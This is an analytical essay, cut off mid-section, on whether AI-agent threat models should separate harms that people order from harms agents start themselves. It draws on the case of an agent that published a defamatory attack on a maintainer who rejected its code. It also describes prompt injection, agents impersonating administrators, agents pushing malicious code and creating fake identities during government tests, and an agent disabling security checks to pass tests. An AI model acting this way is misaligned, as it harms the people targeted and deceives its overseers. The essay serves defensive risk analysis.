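# Should threat models ignore whether a harmful agent action originated with a human?

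## The dispute and the case that raised it

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause harm, how it could happen, how likely and severe the harm is, and which defences apply. Security engineers have long written threat models for ordinary software, and they now also write them for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can take actions over many steps as well as answer questions. When an agent does harm, a person may have asked for it, may have set the agent up in a way that made it likely, or may have had no part in it. Whether a threat model needs to distinguish these cases became a subject of dispute in February 2026, after an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected the agent's code.

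### What the agent did

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explained that a surge of poor machine-written contributions had led the project to require that every code change have a human behind it who could show that they understood it.

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. The agent used an account on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers keep their code, to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept or close. Rathbun (2026) reported in *Two Hours of War*, the agent's own log of the episode, that the change cut the time for one small operation by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request, saying the issue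 was for human contributors. He explained in a second post that he had written the issue himself as an exercise for newcomers. The maintainers later judged the improvement too fragile to merge anyway.

The agent then searched Shambaugh's GitHub record and found at least seven accepted performance patches. It picked one with a 25% gain to compare with the 36% gain from its own rejected patch. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", published it on its website and linked to it from the closed request. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also used personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent's log listed "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. About two hours passed between the agent's first submission and its public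 attack.

An apology then appeared on the agent's blog, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had read the agent's blog and not his account. Ars Technica, a technology news site, had to retract its article on the story because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

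### The personality file and the operator

MJ Rathbun's operator, the person or organisation that set up and ran the agent, eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and Shambaugh published the operator's account in a fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described a "social experiment" in which an agent would find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, a public record of the case, identifies neither the operator nor the underlying model.

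The operator supervised the agent only loosely. The agent scheduled its own reminders to look for projects, check for mentions and answer comments, and it kept a blog so that the operator could follow along. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator never explained why.

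Every OpenClaw agent has a plain-text file called SOUL.md, which sets its character and is read by the model at the start of each session. MJ Rathbun's file began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It encouraged strong opinions and support for free speech, and its "Don't stand down" section included the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A single rule prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaks of private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". The file did not call for an attack on anyone or contain jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

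The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it. The operator could not tell when the lines about not standing down and about free speech were added, so it is unclear how much of the agent's character a human wrote. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction.

### "The exact scenario doesn't matter"

Shambaugh thought it mattered little whether a person had prompted the attack. In the second post, written before the operator appeared, he argued that the agent had been willing to carry it out either way, and that one person with a hundred such agents could now harm thousands of people. He saw only "a distinction with little difference" between a few bad actors directing large swarms of agents and some fraction of badly supervised agents rewriting their own goals. After the operator gave an account, Shambaugh still held that "the exact scenario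 doesn't matter", because personalised harassment is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". He added that if an agent can drift into publishing an attack, someone who wants one can easily get it. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI tools closely, had similarly observed that the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, and that prompting one to do it would also be "trivial".

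The opposing view is that the right remedy depends on who or what started the action, because a penalty may deter a person who orders attacks but doesn't deter a model that produces them unasked. A commenter named "ag" argued a version of this under Shambaugh's second post, complaining that when human intent is hard to tell apart from machine output, people can pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent error.

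Shambaugh's evidence that such attacks are hard to trace, "cheap" and "effective" is uneven. They do seem hard to trace, since the operator came forward voluntarily and stayed anonymous. "Cheap" fits an operator who typed five to ten words at a time, though nobody has published what the agent cost to run. The evidence for "effective" is weaker. The figure of a quarter of commenters siding with the agent is one man's impression of what he read, the code stayed out of matplotlib, and Shambaugh thought his quick public reply had contained the damage for the time being.

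Shambaugh's claim is also narrower than the phrase "doesn't matter" suggests. He granted that the degree of autonomy interests safety researchers, and said only that it does not change what the incident means "for the rest of us", the people the next agent might target. For them the point is hard to dispute, because a defamatory post does the same damage whoever ordered it. But in a third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, he called for laws on operator liability and for ways to trace agents to their owners. Those measures are of little use unless somebody at some point needs to know who was behind an agent.

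### The parts of a threat model

A threat model has six parts, and filling them in for this case shows where the dispute bites.

| Part | What goes in it | Entry for an attack like MJ Rathbun's |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What someone stands to lose | A maintainer's reputation; the project's freedom to refuse code |
| Source | Who or what could set the harm going | The operator, an outsider, the agent's set-up, the model itself |
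| Path | The steps from the source to the loss | Search the target's record, write the post, publish it, link to it |
| Likelihood | How often to expect it, for a given number of agents and period | Unknown; Shambaugh knew of no earlier case |
| Severity | How bad the loss is when it happens | From a passing nuisance to a lost job, if an employer's AI finds the post and believes it |
| Defence | What prevents, interrupts or limits the harm | Human approval before the agent publishes; quick removal by the hosting site |

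The origin of an action, meaning the person, model or circumstance that first set it in motion, belongs under "source". The dispute is therefore whether a modeller can change the source without changing the other five entries. The asset and the path can mostly stay the same. An agent ordered to smear Shambaugh and an agent that drifted into it could have issued the same commands to GitHub in the same order.

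The likelihood of a harmful action can depend on whether it originated with a human. There is no reason to expect the number of people who want to harass a maintainer to rise and fall with the number of agents running with a combative personality file. The origin can also determine whether a defence works. Requiring the agent to get its operator's approval before publishing anything would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun if the operator's account is true and the operator had read the drafts, but it would offer no protection if the operator ordered the attack.

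### Four origins

An instructed action is a harmful action that the operator or a user asked for. If MJ Rathbun's operator had typed "write something that shames this maintainer", the post would have been an instructed action.

A configured action is a harmful action that nobody asked for, but that a person made likely through the personality, goal or permissions they gave the agent. For example, if someone gives an agent a swaggering personality and a public blog, and nobody reviews its posts before they appear, it may well insult somebody eventually.

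An injected action comes from an outsider whose text the agent read and obeyed. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the web pages or messages it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should obey. A stranger might leave a comment on a pull request telling any agent that reads it to post its operator's passwords. Kim Bruning, a reader commenting on Shambaugh's third post, reported many injection attempts around MJ Rathbun's blog and code.

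An unprompted action is a harmful action that the agent chose while pursuing an ordinary or authorised task. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, described OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks together. Some of them posed as one of the site's administrators, using a username with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". Moody dislikes the word "rogue" for such cases because it makes the software sound like a person with a grudge. "Unprompted" suggests this less, since it means only that nobody asked for the harmful step, whatever in the model's training or task produced it.

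Real cases do not always fit one heading. If the operator wrote the combative lines in MJ Rathbun's file, the attack was a configured action. If the agent added them itself over days of editing, the attack looks more like an unprompted action, although a person still chose to run software that lets an agent rewrite its own character. Causes can also combine, as when an agent with wider permissions than it needs reads a malicious comment and leaks a password. The origin is injection because the outsider's text triggered the leak, but narrower permissions would have prevented it.

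Two older terms, misuse and misalignment, only partly match these headings. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses a model to bring about. OpenAI reported an example, a covert influence campaign whose operators had ChatGPT write social media posts to promote a sham think tank that praised Russia and criticized Western countries. Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developer and operator intend. Instructed harm is usually misuse, and so is most injected harm, though in that case the person misusing the agent is not the one running it. Unprompted harm is evidence of misalignment. Configured harm fits neither term well, because it can happen without anyone wanting the damage, and the model may have been playing the part it was given. Shambaugh called his case the first of its kind for misaligned behavior "in the wild", but he also thought the attack followed quite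 naturally from the personality file. A threat model that covered only misuse and misalignment could easily have left out MJ Rathbun.

### Who started it, who meant it, who answers for it

Arguments about the case often treat three questions as one: who started the action, who intended the harm, and who is responsible for it. These questions can have different answers. By the operator's account, the agent started the attack and no human intended it, but that does not mean no human is responsible. The operator gave the agent its accounts, told it to respond without asking, and left it running afterwards. An outsider who injects an action both starts the harm and intends it, but the operator may still owe the victim something for leaving the agent open to strangers' orders.

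In *Humans are Still Responsible When AI Causes Damage*, Hulio (2026), who heads an AI company, discussed OpenAI's disclosures of what its own agents had done. Hulio argued that an agent's disobedience can explain an incident but cannot settle who is responsible, because people chose the agent's tools and permissions and authorised it to run. Daniel Feenberg, commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), said more bluntly that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. Feenberg also doubted that the agent had acted alone, since no outsider had seen the prompt, but even someone who accepts the operator's full account can still hold the operator responsible.

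Even when it is clear who should answer for an agent's actions, nobody may do so. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable and reports finding 17 of them in OpenClaw, based partly on the MJ Rathbun incident. In that incident, the agent, which went by a human name, was the only actor that anyone could identify. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the policies of six open-source projects and found that only those of matplotlib and LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, covered an agent acting with no human contributor behind it. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) found gaps in the law as well, especially around the companies that develop the models.

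Whether it matters that a harmful action originated with a human depends on the decision being made. An engineer deciding whether an agent should be able to publish at all may not need to know who would start an attack, but an investigator's job is to find out, and a court may care a great deal about intent. It makes sense to ask about origin again at each decision as it arises: listing the scenarios, estimating how much each one matters, testing the agent, deciding on release, choosing safeguards and, after an incident, investigating it and assigning responsibility.

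## Listing the scenarios: start from causes or from losses

An analyst can list the scenarios in a threat model by starting from causes, identifying who or what might set off a harm and following each one forward to a loss. The analyst can also start from losses, listing the outcomes to prevent and working back to whatever could produce them. Starting from causes requires separating people from machines at the outset, but an analyst who starts from losses can leave that until near the end.

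We can compare them using one scenario, in which an agent submits malicious code to a public software project. This has already happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, starting on 26 July 2026, during hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, many of which were deceptive attempts to get real developers to accept malicious code. The institute contained the activity, and nobody has identified any resulting harm.

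Suppose a company runs an agent that finds bugs in public software and submits fixes from its own account, much as MJ Rathbun did. The company has to write a threat model for the agent.

### Starting from causes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) for federal agencies. The guide distinguishes four kinds of threat source: hostile attacks, human errors, structural failures of equipment or software that the organisation controls, and disasters or failures beyond its control.

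The kind of source determines what the analyst has to find out next. For a hostile source, NIST bases likelihood on the adversary's capability, intent and targeting (whom or what they are after). For the other three it relies on historical records and other data. In every case the estimate covers a stated period and combines the chance that the event begins with the chance that it then does harm. For the coding agent, the list might look like this:

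| Source | Entry | Evidence for the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attack | An employee orders the agent to hide a backdoor, a secret way into the program, in a fix (instructed) | The employee's capability, intent and targets |
| Hostile attack | A stranger's comment tells the agent to add a poisoned library (injected) | The stranger's capability, intent and targets |
| Human error | An engineer sets the agent a hacking exercise and forgets to cut off its internet access (configured) | Records of similar mistakes |
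| Structural failure | The model plants code in a real project as a step towards finishing its task (unprompted) | The model's past behaviour |
| Failure beyond the company's control | An outside code-scanning service goes down and a bad change passes unchecked | Outage records |

Starting from causes makes the analyst think about how people respond to defences. Unlike power cuts, adversaries who meet a safeguard may wait, pick a weaker target, commit more resources or change their method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". If the company filters out one malicious comment, the stranger can reword it, so the number of comments blocked last year is a poor guide to how many will get through next year.

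The entry for the model's own conduct fits the scheme badly. NIST defines an adversary as an individual, group, organisation or government, so an unprompted action by a model falls under structural failure, alongside broken disks. An analyst who followed the scheme literally would estimate its frequency from past records and never ask what the agent might do after a safeguard blocked its first attempt. But Reuters, in a story that AI Incident Database attaches to the July incident, reported that an agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems, which a broken disk cannot do. It would be safer to ask about threat shifting wherever a model chooses the next step, whether or not a person is behind it.

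The list also has gaps. The first four entries stop once the malicious code reaches the project, and only the scanner outage concerns what happens afterwards. The list omits a maintainer who approves code without reading it, and what the company should do if it learns a month later that its agent submitted a backdoor. An analyst could add these, but a list of sources gives no particular reason to think of them. NIST warns that the choice of starting point can leave some risks unidentified, and suggests supplementing a list of threats with one that starts from impacts. It also points out that a single event can have many sources. A server might go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure.

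### Starting from losses

STPA-Sec (System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is a loss-first method that its developers adapted from safety engineering. They observed that safety specialists plan for well-meaning people who make mistakes and security specialists plan for people who mean harm, though both try to prevent the same losses. They kept intent in the analysis but moved it to the end, reasoning that designers control their own system but have little control over who attacks it.

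The analyst first names the unacceptable losses, then the unsafe system states that could lead to them. For the coding agent, one loss is that people install software with a backdoor. The unsafe state that could lead to this loss is a released version containing code that no trustworthy reviewer has understood.

Next the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The company instructs the agent, the agent submits code to the project, the maintainers accept or reject it, and a release system sends accepted code to users. Information comes back in the other direction as test results, review comments and complaints. At each link an action can be unsafe in four ways: it can happen when it is dangerous, fail to happen when it is needed, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or go on for too long or stop too soon. That gives entries such as these:

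- The agent submits a change that contains a backdoor.
- The company finds out and does not warn the project.
- A maintainer merges the change before the security scan has finished.
- The company keeps the agent running after maintainers complain.

The analyst asks only at this stage how each of these could happen, and the possible causes include deliberate acts as well as mistakes and malfunctions. Much depends on what the person or program in control believes. A maintainer might merge the backdoor because they think someone competent has checked it. They could have misread a comment or been fooled by a fake reviewer's account, and requiring approval from two known maintainers would help in both cases.

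Three of the four entries concern what people do around the agent, which the cause-first list mostly left out. The first entry also covers all four origins and any cause nobody has thought of yet. But the list doesn't show how often to expect a backdoor, or whether whoever is behind it will try again. It also leaves out that an employee's sign-off is no defence if that employee ordered the backdoor.

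The developers reported that the parent safety method found every loss scenario that older techniques found, and many more, apparently with less effort. When they described the security version in 2014, they had only early case studies, and a formal comparison with professional attackers was still under way, so the case for it rested more on argument than on measurement. *SAFE and Secure* proposes a related method in which analysts record the immediate effect of an error on a component separately from its cause, so that one list of effects can serve both safety and security.

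### The price of ignoring the cause

An analyst who leaves out the cause of a harmful action has to design for the worst possible cause. Computer scientists have worked out how much more this requires for services that run on several machines so that they can survive the failure of a few.

Designers can assume that a faulty machine only crashes, meaning that it stops answering but never sends anything false. Common protocols that rely on this assumption need 2m + 1 machines to tolerate m faults. Designers can instead assume that a faulty machine might do anything, including sending contradictory messages to different neighbours. Engineers call these faults "Byzantine", after a story about treacherous generals that Lamport, Shostak and Pease used in 1982. They proved that tolerating m such faults takes at least 3m + 1 machines if the messages are unsigned.

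Three machines, for example, cannot tolerate one Byzantine fault. Suppose A sends B an order to go ahead, and C sends B a message saying that A's order was to stop. B cannot tell whether A sent contradictory orders or C misreported the order it received. This result applies only to unsigned messages, because C could not forge an order that needed A's signature.

A counting argument from later protocols shows where the extra machines come from. If there are n machines and m of them may be silent, the service can wait for only n − m answers before it acts. Any two groups of that size have at least n − 2m machines in common, and those shared machines carry one decision over to the next. If faulty machines only crash, one shared machine is enough:

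n − 2m ≥ 1, so n ≥ 2m + 1

If faulty machines can send false messages, up to m of the shared machines may be doing so, and the overlap has to include at least one more:

n − 2m ≥ m + 1, so n ≥ 3m + 1

Tolerating one fault therefore takes three machines if faulty machines simply stop, and four if they can behave arbitrarily. Tolerating ten faults takes 21 or 31. The second assumption always requires less than 50% more machines, and a bank might gladly pay for them to avoid arguing about whether a fault was sabotage or a bad memory chip.

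The numbers don't carry over to agents, but the company faces a similar choice when it checks its agent's work. It can ask the agent which files it changed if it assumes the agent only makes honest mistakes. If it assumes the agent might conceal something, it has to compare the files itself, which takes more effort but works whether the concealment began with an employee, a stranger's comment or the model.

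Causes also matter when choosing m, because the formula gives the number of machines needed to tolerate m faults, not the number of faults to expect at once. Independent hardware failures rarely hit many machines in the same hour, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the machines' shared software can take over all of them. Similarly, if five copies of a model review the same change, a comment that fools one could fool them all. So even a safeguard meant to work against any cause needs an estimate of how many of its parts could fail together, and making that estimate requires thinking about causes.

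### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk often sort scenarios into misuse and accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) attacked this division for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Krueger argued that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and so excuses developers who knew of the danger, while "misuse" suggests a villain who got exactly what they wanted. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but Krueger thought plenty of people would accept some risk of it for a large personal gain, and expected AI companies to be reckless by default.

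Several people who work on AI safety objected in the comments. Steven Byrnes wanted a way to distinguish catastrophes that the people who switched on an AI had wanted from those they had not, because newcomers tend to assume that somebody must have wanted the catastrophe. Rob Bensinger conceded that the terminology might not be ideal but wrote that "the concepts themselves are very natural". Rohin Shah addressed only the wording. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural", Krueger's preferred word, sounds as though nobody in particular did wrong.

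Krueger then clarified that the main objection was to treating the two words as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that it was a poor one. Byrnes gave the example of a war where each side orders its AI to win and the fighting kills everyone. Neither AI disobeyed, and it would be odd to call either side's conduct misuse. Byrnes still saw a fairly solid line between an AI doing what its designers intended and doing what they never wanted. Krueger doubted that line too, because the designers in the war example had not intended extinction.

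Much of this is an argument about blame, which a threat model can record separately from cause. The most useful comment for a modeller came from a reader called zeshen, who defended the categories because they point to different remedies. With guns, safety protocols can prevent an actor from firing a real weapon mistaken for a prop, laws and security can reduce school shootings, and better international relations can prevent wars. Krueger replied, without elaborating, that AI is "highly non-analogous with guns". That may well be true, but it doesn't affect the point about remedies, and different remedies are a good reason to keep two entries apart.

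Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already proposed a third perspective in 2019, which another reader quoted under Krueger's post. Besides misuse and accident, they wanted analysts to consider structure, or how a technology "shapes the broader environment". It might, for instance, make attack harder to distinguish from defence, or reward companies for taking risks that fall on the public. (NIST's "structural failures" are something else, namely faults in equipment and software.)

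The coding agent shows why structure is worth including. If agents flood public projects with patches, as they had already begun to at matplotlib, volunteers have less time to read each one, and a backdoor is more likely to get through. This can happen without anyone being malicious or careless. The flood makes every origin of a backdoor more dangerous but doesn't insert one itself. NIST calls this a predisposing condition, and an analyst can note it against each entry it affects without giving it its own entry.

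Harms that need both a person and an AI are harder to fit into any set of categories. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagined a businessman, Bob, who is thinking of buying an AI system to plan his company's strategy, which would make the difference between thriving and struggling. Bob suspects that if everyone does this, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years, and he buys it anyway. Eventually the systems pour all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses going. This sounds like misalignment because the systems are satisfying their own values, but it also sounds like misuse because it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. "They chose it together", Grace wrote, and described this as a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy.

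In a more ordinary case, the coding agent might sometimes disable a security check to make its tests pass, and the company might know this but keep the agent because its fixes get accepted faster. The harm would require both the agent's habit and the company's tolerance of it.

Bensinger offered a rule for some mixed cases. If someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but can't control it, the result counts as an accident, because the person's aims made no difference to the outcome. The rule works for predicting what the AI will do but is less helpful for prevention, because stopping the would-be dictator would also have averted the disaster.

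### How the databases code origin

Researchers who catalogue AI risks have to classify these cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks extracted from 74 existing frameworks. The database codes each risk by "entity" (whether a decision or action by a human or an AI caused it) and "intent" (whether it was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal). It uses "Other" when either is ambiguous or unspecified.

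The AI Incident Database uses an automatic classifier to apply the same codes to real events, and gives totals for 988 of them. That is only part of its collection, since its incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The most recent breakdown of the risks is in the 2025 revision of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The MIT database held 1,612 risks at the time.

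| Code | Share of 1,612 published risks | Share of 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: human | 39% | 28% |
| Entity: AI | 41% | 71% |
| Entity: other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent: intentional | 34% | 42% |
| Intent: unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| Intent: other | 31% | 1% |

The two columns count different things. Slattery and colleagues counted descriptions of risks in other people's frameworks, so 41% is the share of those descriptions that present an AI as the cause. The incident column depends on what people chose to report. Neither column measures how likely a particular agent is to do harm unprompted.

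"Other" almost disappears in the incident column. Real events may come with more detail than general descriptions of risk, but the coding method could also contribute. The MIT group runs an Incident Tracker that uses language models to classify the same database's reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which each model had to choose a single category per question. Two human experts independently coded the same ten incidents, then agreed on final codes. Every model matched the final codes on cause more often than the experts had originally matched each other, so the experts must have disagreed about some of the causes. The group has suggested scoring how relevant each category is to an incident, which would suit mixed cases better.

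The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that about half of all incidents in its tracker are intentional, compared with 42% in the smaller set, and its timeline shows the proportion rising each year. The group warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that some classifications are probably wrong.

The codes separate the four origins only roughly. An employee who orders a backdoor and a stranger who injects one are both coded as human and intentional, although the company needs different defences against them. A configured action could count as human and unintentional, because a person chose the permissions without wanting the harm. The unprompted action is hard to code because the definition of intent does not specify whose goal counts. If an agent plants a backdoor to finish its task, the backdoor is an expected outcome of pursuing the agent's goal but an unexpected outcome of pursuing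 the company's.

Of the 988 incidents, 416 are intentional, but only 281 have a human as the entity and 8 have "other", so at least 127 must be both "AI" and "intentional". Many of these may be deepfakes, the most common type of incident in the tracker, which people usually make on purpose. It would be a serious mistake to read the 71% as the share of harm that AI systems started by themselves.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) includes newer frameworks that divide risks differently. One from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sorts them into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk, while one by Chin treats entity and intent as two of seven separate attributes. Separate attributes are more convenient for a threat model because a mixed case doesn't have to fit under one heading.

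Incidents can also be coded by how closely a person was supervising the system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* use three levels: the system runs with no simultaneous human oversight, a person watches and can override it, or the system makes suggestions and a person decides. MJ Rathbun would probably belong at the first level even if its operator had ordered the attack. An engineer deciding where to add an approval step may find the level of supervision more useful to know than who started the attack.

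### When two origins need separate entries

The most practical approach is to start from losses, write one entry for each unsafe action, and then list the origins that could lead to it. Two origins need separate entries if exchanging one for the other would change either of these:

1. Whether a planned defence works, including after the first attempt fails.
2. The evidence that the analyst would use to estimate the likelihood.

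One scenario entry can name both human and agent origins unless the engineering requires separate entries. A legal definition that depends on human involvement may also require them.

This applies to alternative causes, each of which is enough to produce the harm. Joint causes belong in the same entry, because removing any one of them prevents the harm. The agent that disables security checks and the company that tolerates it form one entry with two possible fixes. The scanner outage from the cause-first list is also a joint cause, since it does harm only if there is a bad change to let through.

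For the company, "the agent submits a change that contains a backdoor" becomes at least three entries. The instructed version needs its own entry because an employee who ordered the backdoor will approve it. The injected version needs one because its likelihood depends on outsiders, who can reword their comments after each failure. The configured and unprompted versions can share an entry if the company relies on cutting off internet access and checking every submission, and if it estimates the likelihood of both versions by running the agent as it is set up. If the company plans to rewrite the agent's goals or personality instead, it should separate them, because the rewrite might fix the configured version but not the unprompted one.

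The project's maintainers need fewer entries. They see only the code and the account that sent it, and a careful review works the same way whoever wrote the backdoor. If they also rely on banning accounts, they need two entries, one for sources that will come back under another name and one for sources that won't. The first includes determined people and, judging by the fake identities in July, some agents that nobody is directing.

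## Calculating when the origin of an action changes the decision

Sorting the entries in a threat model by origin takes time, and it is only worth doing if the result could change what somebody does. Shambaugh's remark that "the exact scenario doesn't matter" implies that it couldn't. Set out in full, the argument for ignoring origin has four premises:

1. The harmful action is cheap to induce.
2. It scales, because one person can run many agents.
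3. The harm is the same whatever its origin.
4. The best defence is the same whatever its origin.

The conclusion is that anyone choosing a defence can ignore an action's origin. Shambaugh argued for the first three premises but never stated the one about defences, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose an agent will publish a smear for anyone who types one sentence, one person can order a thousand smears, and each does as much damage as a smear nobody ordered. Suppose also that the only possible defences are closing the accounts of people who order smears and retraining the model to stop producing them unasked. The first three premises are true here, but the right choice depends on how many of the smears people are ordering.

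If the same defence is best whatever the action's origin, the other premises hardly affect which defence to choose. That defence is still best if the action is expensive, or if smears ordered by a human do more harm than smears no human ordered. The action's low cost and scale are good reasons to spend money on a defence, but they don't help in choosing which one.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind group severe risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because they think bad human actors and bad AI require significantly different defences. Against misuse, they would train the model to refuse harmful requests, limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and secure the model against theft. Against misalignment, they would improve the supervision of training and then treat the model as an untrusted insider.

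Monitoring and access limits appear on both of their lists, but the access limits differ. Those against misuse control who can use the model, while those against misalignment restrict what the model itself can access. Vetting customers does not stop an agent from misbehaving while it works for a vetted customer. Monitoring is a better candidate for a shared defence, because a monitor that examines actions could catch a smear whether a human or the agent initiated it.

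A defence can also reduce the risk from one origin while raising the risk from another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably pursues its operators' goals will also pursue bad ones. They are mainly concerned with AGI, hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every cognitive task, but they think a milder version of the tradeoff might exist today and that some approaches to alignment could avoid it in principle. A modeller therefore has to check whether the particular defences available involve this tradeoff.

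### The harm that gets past a defence

For each defence m, the modeller can estimate how much harm would remain:

expected harm under m = sum over origins of (N × p × s × f)

For each origin, N is the number of opportunities in a period, p is the probability that an opportunity leads to the action, s is the severity of the harm, and f is the share of actions that m fails to stop. An opportunity is a person's request for the action if it is instructed, or a run of the agent on an ordinary task if it is unprompted. If people make 500 requests in a month and the agent obeys one in ten, there are 50 instructed actions. If the agent also runs 100,000 ordinary tasks, each with a one in 10,000 chance of the same action, there are 10 unprompted ones.

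*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates AI risk by multiplying frequency, probability and harm, as risk analysts do in many industries. It splits the frequency of misuse into the number of people who might try and the number of attempts each makes, since AI could increase either. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the added risk. The paper warns against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now.

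Murray and colleagues also estimate how much harm would occur without AI, so they can work out how much AI adds. They note that this applies differently to loss of control, which has no such baseline. The same distinction applies to smears. Some people who order a smear from an agent would otherwise have written it themselves, and may still do so if the agent refuses, but if an agent is stopped from producing a smear unasked, nobody writes it instead.

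Some experimental evidence supports multiplying opportunity by probability. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes 1,200 runs with five models in six kinds of work. The experimenters varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the constraints on the agent, and whether it had a practical way to act unsafely. Goal pressure had a modest, uneven effect. Loss of control emerged when constraints were weakened and the agent could carry out an unsafe option, and neither condition had the same effect alone. Runs in which the agent has no means of doing the harm therefore shouldn't count towards N.

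*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a high measured rate of loss of control could come from an agent that keeps attempting forbidden things, an environment that lets them through, or both. If a modeller enters such a rate as p and then multiplies it by f, the same defence may reduce the estimate twice, so p has to be the rate of attempts before the defence applies.

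### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company hosts an agent for paying users and expects 60 published smears a month, all equally harmful. It doesn't know whether people order 50 and the agent produces 10 unprompted, or people order 10 and the agent produces 50 unprompted. It can afford only one of three defences.

The company could put a filter between the agent and the web. This safeguard is origin-neutral because it would block 80% of both instructed and unprompted smears. The other two options are origin-dependent. Checking users' identities and closing bad accounts would stop 90% of the instructed smears and none of the unprompted ones. Retraining the model would stop 20% of the instructed smears and 90% of the unprompted ones.

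| Defence | Smears left if 50 are instructed and 10 unprompted | Smears left if 10 are instructed and 50 unprompted | Average if both mixes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| User checks | 15 | 51 | 33 |
| Retraining | 41 | 13 | 27 |

If blocking costs the same as user checks or retraining, the company should choose it and doesn't need to know who is behind the smears. Without blocking, user checks are much better if people order most of the smears, and retraining is much better if they don't.

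Blocking is the best choice here because it is fairly good against both origins, and the company can't rule out either mix. Against either origin alone, it isn't the best defence. In general, origin is irrelevant to the choice exactly when one defence is best for every plausible mix of origins.

The best defence depends on how many of the smears people plausibly ordered. If there are 60 smears, blocking is best as long as people ordered between 9 and 53 of them. If they ordered 58, user checks would leave only about 8. The number of smears each defence leaves changes linearly with the number people ordered, so a defence that is best at both the lowest and highest plausible numbers is also best for every number in between. The modeller therefore only has to check those two extremes.

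Origin can matter again when the filter has side effects. Suppose it also holds up legitimate posts, and the company considers this as bad as two extra smears a month. Blocking is then as bad as 14 smears a month in total. That is still better than user checks when most smears are instructed, but worse than retraining when most are unprompted.

The company might instead pay for both user checks and retraining. If neither affects how well the other works, together they would leave 5 smears in the first mix and about 6 in the second. This beats blocking in both cases, so the choice again doesn't depend on the mix, although someone had to think about origins to come up with the combination. The plan would look worse if retraining had the side effect that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, which is making the agent more obedient. If that raised the number of instructed smears by 20%, retraining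 alone would leave 61 smears in the first mix, one more than doing nothing.

### The value of knowing the mix

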